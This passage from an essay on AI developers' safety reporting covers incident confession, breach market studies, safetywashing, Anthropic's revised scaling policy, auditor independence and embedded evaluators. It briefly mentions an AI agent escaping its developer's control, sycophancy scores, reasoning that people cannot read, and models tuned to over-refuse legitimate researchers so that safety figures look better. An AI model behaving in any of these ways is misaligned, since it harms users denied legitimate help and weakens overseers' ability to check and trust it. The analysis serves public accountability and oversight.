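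Experiments with companies have found a similar effect, but not in every case. *Softening the blow* (2013) compared consumers' reactions to the same negative information when it came from the company and when it came from a third party. Confessing considerably reduced the damage for companies with a poor reputation, because it made people trust them more. For companies with a good reputation, it made no difference who disclosed it. If this applies to AI, the developers that the public distrusts most have the most to gain from disclosing their failures first.

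Readers can also see a confession as a tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that confessing worked when participants weren't explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Some readers suspect that AI companies publish frightening results because danger makes a product sound powerful, and a confession is unlikely to persuade them otherwise. The effect may also depend on culture. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real cases, some Western and some not, and concluded that the strategy isn't equally effective everywhere.

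In other experiments, doctors and politicians who explained why they were confessing, or how they had noticed their mistake, seemed more trustworthy and credible but no more expert. An AI developer that reports losing control of an agent could likewise persuade people that it is honest but leave them doubting its competence, and a bank choosing a supplier cares about both.

The main limitation of this research is that the crisis experiments mostly compare a company breaking bad news itself with someone else breaking it. That comparison fits an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which the victim already knew about. It is a poor guide to a failure that only a few engineers saw, because the realistic alternative to admitting it is that nobody finds out. The mock trials included that alternative in their third group, the jurors who never heard the evidence, and a defendant would obviously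 prefer those jurors.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examines the University of Michigan's hospitals, which began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. New lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. The study had no comparison group, so part of the fall may have had other causes. The hospitals also paid people they had harmed, which publishing an incident report does not involve.

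### What share prices reveal about data breaches

Data breaches are probably the closest large set of comparable events, and several researchers have measured how share prices reacted to them.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* | Abnormal returns over two days | A fall of 2.1% |
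| Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* | Abnormal returns around the announcement | A fall of about 0.6%, which soon became too small to distinguish from chance |
| Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* | Returns in the month of discovery | A fall of 0.7% if the company disclosed the attack, and 3.6% if it withheld the attack and outsiders found it |

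The study by Amir and colleagues is the most relevant because it separates companies that admitted their failures from companies whose failures were exposed by others. Taken at face value, its results imply that a company worth $100 billion would lose $700 million by admitting a failure and $3.6 billion if others exposed it. Staying silent would then have a lower expected loss than admitting the failure only if the chance of exposure were below about 19%.

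But Amir and colleagues conclude that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones, as the theory of costly disclosure predicts. Some of the 3.6% is therefore a reaction to a worse attack rather than to the company's decision to withhold it. They also estimate that managers tend to disclose once investors already think there is a 40% chance of an attack, so some of these disclosures revealed less than they seemed to.

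Share prices also reflect several costs, such as repairs, fines and lost customers, only some of which come from a damaged reputation. Makridis (2021), in *Do Data Breaches Damage Reputation?*, measured companies' reputations more directly and found a clear decline, of 5–9%, only after the largest and most prominent breaches. A developer could reasonably infer that most of the small incidents it reports will be forgotten. It can't infer much about a large one, because data breaches don't usually make customers doubt how the product itself will behave, as an AI failure might.

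### Why growth doesn't prove that candour was free

Anthropic's business grew quickly after the blackmail headlines, but its admissions may still have slowed that growth. Suppose a developer's annual revenue rises from $20 billion to $40 billion in a year when it reports several failures, and would have reached $42 billion without the bad publicity. The publicity cost the developer $2 billion in revenue that year, but its accounts would show only that revenue had doubled.

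Timing makes sales as hard to interpret as share prices, because customers learn about a model's faults on the same day that they get a better product. If customers left OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, for example, they could have been reacting to the attack, the slow explanation or a rival's new model.

The warning-label experiment and user interviews described earlier suggest that bad news puts off some consumers, but neither result can be used to estimate lost revenue.

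Developers could estimate the damage better with their own data. The Medicare story got far more attention in Australia than elsewhere, so OpenAI could compare the change in its Australian subscriptions after 24 September with the change in similar countries, such as New Zealand and Canada. If subscriptions grew by 1% in Australia and 4% in the others, OpenAI probably lost about 3% of its Australian subscribers because of the story. This estimate would include the damage from the whole affair, including the intrusion and the delay.

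A developer could measure how customers respond to its candour by sending its next incident report directly to a random half of its business customers. The other half could still find the report online, but fewer of them would read it. If the first group renewed its contracts less often, the company could estimate how much business it loses when customers read its admissions, whereas a higher renewal rate would give it a commercial reason to publicise them.

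## How can informative reporting be told from show?

A report can be entirely accurate and still not help readers judge anything important. The best test of whether a report is informative is whether it could have embarrassed the company that published it. Readers learn nothing about a model's safety from a sentence the company would have written whether the model was safe or dangerous. Evidence from restaurants, hospitals and mines suggests that even an informative report may change little unless it reaches people who can act on it.

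### Seeing without understanding

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises the assumption that someone who can see inside a system can also understand and control it. This assumption underlies requests for companies to open the "black box" of their algorithms. The paper describes ten limits of transparency, several of which apply to AI developers' reports.

The first problem is that people can see information without understanding it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can look at all of its billions of numbers, but can't tell from them whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

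Readers may also lack the power to do anything about what they learn. Publicity works by shaming those it exposes, and some companies don't mind. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, which trade in personal information and have survived years of calls for openness, partly because people can rarely trace a fact about themselves back to its source. If nothing changes after a company is exposed, the public may become more cynical.

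Volume can also hide important facts. An organisation may bury them by accident, or it may answer a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper so that nobody finds the damaging page. A reader of a 300-page system card usually can't tell whether a fact was buried deliberately.

Transparency washing means publishing material that looks open but doesn't let outsiders check or judge anything important. A company can do it without lying, and even without meaning to. OpenAI's vague summary of its training data, written to satisfy a California law, is a borderline case. It is merely minimal as a legal disclosure, but it would become transparency washing if OpenAI cited it as evidence of openness about its data.

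### Safety scores that rise with capability

A related problem is safetywashing, in which a company presents a general improvement in its models as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how easily this could happen. It statistically combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as maths problems and medical exam questions, into one capability score per model. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

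They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the models come in the same order on both. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (researchers use it to study how people could supervise very capable AI) | 88.8% |
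| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves well in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |

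For comparison, students' scores on the maths sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. TruthfulQA scores are therefore about as closely correlated with general ability as scores on two exams in the same subject are with each other.

A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer for some purposes, so it is reasonable to report its score. But the score is not evidence of special work on safety or of good intentions. A model that can recognise a wrong act may still commit one, and the more capable models in this study were more sycophantic even though they had more knowledge of ethics.

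Ren and colleagues found an example at Google DeepMind, which reported results from one half of a bias test as a measure of safety. The test's creators had included that half only for comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current ones. A low correlation also doesn't make a test good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

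A developer could make its safety scores more informative by also publishing the scores it would have expected from the gain in capability alone. Suppose that among earlier models, truthfulness scores rose 8 points for every 10-point rise in capability. If a new model gains 10 points in capability and 12 in truthfulness, 8 of those 12 points were expected, and the other 4 may be the result of safety work.

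### Why an imperfect report is still useful

Even if most of this criticism is right, a poor report may still be better than none, because it creates a record that people can later compare with what the company did. Without OpenAI's published framework and its August report on the Hugging Face attack, the Midas Project could not have accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and researchers could not have questioned whether its account was complete.

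This partly answers the objection that readers have no power. Most have none, but an attorney general can sue, and California's complaint against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own assurances.

The record is useful only if its statements are specific enough to contradict. If a company quietly overwrites an old policy, readers also lose that record and find it much harder to check what changed. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website, from September 2023 to May 2026, and provides marked-up copies of several, so readers can find every sentence the company dropped in those revisions.

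### Five questions to ask about a claim

Readers can test a claim in a report by asking five questions:

- Is it specific enough to be false?
- Can anyone outside the company check it?
- Would bad news appear?
- Does anyone act on it?
- If the company changes it, does the company explain why?

The third question is the hardest to answer from a single report, but a series of reports can help. Suppose a developer runs ten risk tests for each release, and each has a 10% chance of a worrying result. The chance of a release with no worrying results is 35%, and the chance of five such releases in a row is about 0.5%. If a company has published nothing but good news for years, its models are unusually safe, its tests are too easy, or it is leaving results out.

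Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates the difference between a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim describes how outside experts will review Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its models every three to six months. The weak claim appears in the company's plans for AI that can automate research, where Anthropic says it will "broadly expect to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI".

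| Question | Outside review of Risk Reports | Leading the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Yes. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days | No. It names no practices, rivals or measure |
| Can outsiders check it? | Mostly. Reviewers know what they received, and anyone can see whether a review appears | No. Nobody could say what would disprove it |
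| Would bad news appear? | Probably. Reviewers may publish disagreements and say whether the redactions matter | No |
| Does anyone act on it? | Perhaps. The board and its trustees see the report, but the chief executive and one other officer normally decide | There is nothing to act on |
| Is a change explained? | Yes, in a changelog | Only a change of wording. Anthropic could fall behind its rivals without changing a word |

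Even the strong passage has a weakness, because version 3.0 required the review only if a Risk Report covered a "highly capable" model and was "significantly redacted". The first condition is very demanding, since the model must be able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic decides whether a model meets it. In April 2026 the company improved the procedure by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. Readers who check only whether a promise is precise can easily miss the conditions that determine when it applies.

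### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The same document replaced a well-known promise to pause training. The policy's first version, from 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic couldn't keep up with the necessary safety measures (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include this requirement.

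Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This delay would end once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait if some competitors are careless and close behind.

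Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, better models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models were too hard for a company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports.

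The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that admitting it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that the risk is high and carry on. Its reports should therefore be more honest, but they have fewer consequences.

Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to itself. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single step causing alarm (Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*). Williams and Freund add that a pause would have sent governments a dramatic signal, whereas a report that describes an unacceptable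 risk and then justifies the launch would attract much less attention. They still came to view the update more favourably than at first, because they thought it better for Anthropic to drop a promise openly than to leave one in place that it wouldn't follow.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in version 2 let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". This is the most damaging part of the affair for Anthropic's credibility, because the company benefited from that impression and did little to correct it.

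Anthropic does very well at explaining changes. It published the new text, a long account of its reasons and a changelog. When readers found two passages unclear, it revised them within six weeks, and one revision made clear that the company remains free to pause. But an explanation doesn't help people who acted on the earlier promise, such as an employee who took a job or an official who held back from regulating because of it.

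A developer is likely to keep a voluntary promise only as long as breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose breaking a public promise would cost a developer $1 billion in lost trust. It will keep a promise to publish a $5 million report, but it will probably rewrite a promise to stop training if stopping would cost $10 billion. This fits what happened at Anthropic, which kept the safeguards it could implement "at reasonable costs" and dropped the requirement that could have stopped its business. Outsiders can therefore rely much more on promises of cheap actions, such as publishing test results, than on promises of expensive ones.

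### What disclosure changed in restaurants, hospitals and mines

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C to display in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, that diners began to respond to differences in hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was the standard example of effective disclosure.

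Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) checked the 20% figure with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that the data didn't support it. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness there would have fallen afterwards anyway. Illness fell by the same amount in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

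The higher inspection scores don't prove that restaurants got cleaner, because an inspector can round an 89 up to a 90 to spare a restaurant a B. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, which made the grade almost useless to diners.

Surgeons' report cards had a worse side effect. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that bypass patients in the two states had become healthier before surgery than those elsewhere. Hospital spending on them in the previous year, a sign of how ill they had been, fell by roughly 4–5%. Among elderly heart attack patients as a whole, including those who never had the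 operation, treatment became more expensive and outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

Surgeons could see things about a patient that the official adjustment missed, so they could improve their figures by avoiding difficult cases. In a survey published in 1996, 63% of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

An AI developer that publishes how rarely its model gives dangerous answers about biology can improve that figure by making the model refuse vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. To reveal this, the developer would also have to publish how often the model refuses legitimate questions.

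The report cards also did some good. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, estimated that Pennsylvania surgeons' desire to compare well with their peers improved their results about four times as much as the prospect of more business. By analogy, a published comparison of AI laboratories might be worthwhile even if no customer read it, because engineers would read it and might want to compare well with their peers.

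Mine safety is perhaps the most encouraging example for AI. Since 2010, American law has required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their reports to investors, although anyone could already find these records on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) found that safety citations at these mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines whose owners weren't covered. This improvement came with a drop in productivity of about 0.9%.

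The mining companies disclosed nothing new, but the records now reached investors and the executives who answer to them. The government also defined and collected the figures, so a company couldn't choose a flattering measure. System cards mostly lack both features, because few investors read them and each developer picks its own tests. If a regulator defined a "loss of control" incident and required listed developers to include the yearly count in their annual reports, that might change their behaviour more than adding 50 pages to their system cards would.

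### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor can solve the problem of companies assessing themselves, but only if the auditor is willing to report bad results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private firms that measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. For about half of 473 plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn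 the truth.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. If AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies normally do, the Gujarat problem could return. The risk is greater because the market has so few clients, and a firm that audits three developers loses a third of this business if one of them leaves.

The scope of the audit matters as much as the payment. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticizes California's SB 53 for requiring no independent audit and providing only "disclosure of intentions". Illinois adds that requirement, but an auditor can truthfully certify that a developer followed its framework even if the framework commits it to little.

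Two bills introduced in California in 2025 addressed auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state license private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, and restrict auditors from taking jobs with companies they had just audited. A register makes it easier to exclude bad auditors, although the companies being audited would still pay them.

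Some outside researchers can test a public model without the company's invitation, but the company could close their accounts or sue them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends legal protection for such researchers, which would produce some findings from people the company neither chose nor paid.

### What does an embedded evaluator see?

Public tests can't reveal much about unreleased models or internal security, so the most ambitious form of verification is to put evaluators inside the laboratory. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff access like that of employees. Six of them have company computers and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's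 employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

Anthropic has three levels of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

| Level | Access | Can Anthropic block publication? | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Yes | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
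| Second | More information | No, but it can require some redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | No, but it can require some redactions | METR |

A favourable review from the first level is weak evidence, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the four bad ones, the public would see only the six good ones. METR's findings deserve more trust for this reason. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

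METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Withholding customer data protects Anthropic's clients. The restriction on privileged information could become a loophole, because a company might be able to keep parts of an accident investigation from the evaluators by having its lawyers run it. Withholding the design could also matter for safety, because METR would need to know if a new design let a model reason in a form that people couldn't read.

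Anthropic's criteria for independence are that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR worked without pay on the Claude Opus 5.5 card, so it had no fee to lose. But it still depends on Anthropic for access, which no other organisation can provide. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for their trade secrets. It also reports that experts worry because the laboratories choose who reviews them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose the limits they place on access.

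Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison makes Anthropic look worse, since "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and banks get whole teams of examiners. He has a point about the numbers, but six well-placed people can still find serious problems. The bigger difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish.

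In September 2026 Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary. A company that stopped working with its evaluators would break a public promise and might face a claim that it had misled people, but the accord itself sets no penalty. Companies are therefore most likely to break the pledge when evaluators find a problem that would be expensive for them.

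Lawmakers could fix much of this by no longer letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois could add the cost of the audits to the fees it already plans to charge large developers, assign the auditors itself, and have a second team recheck some of their work, as Gujarat did.
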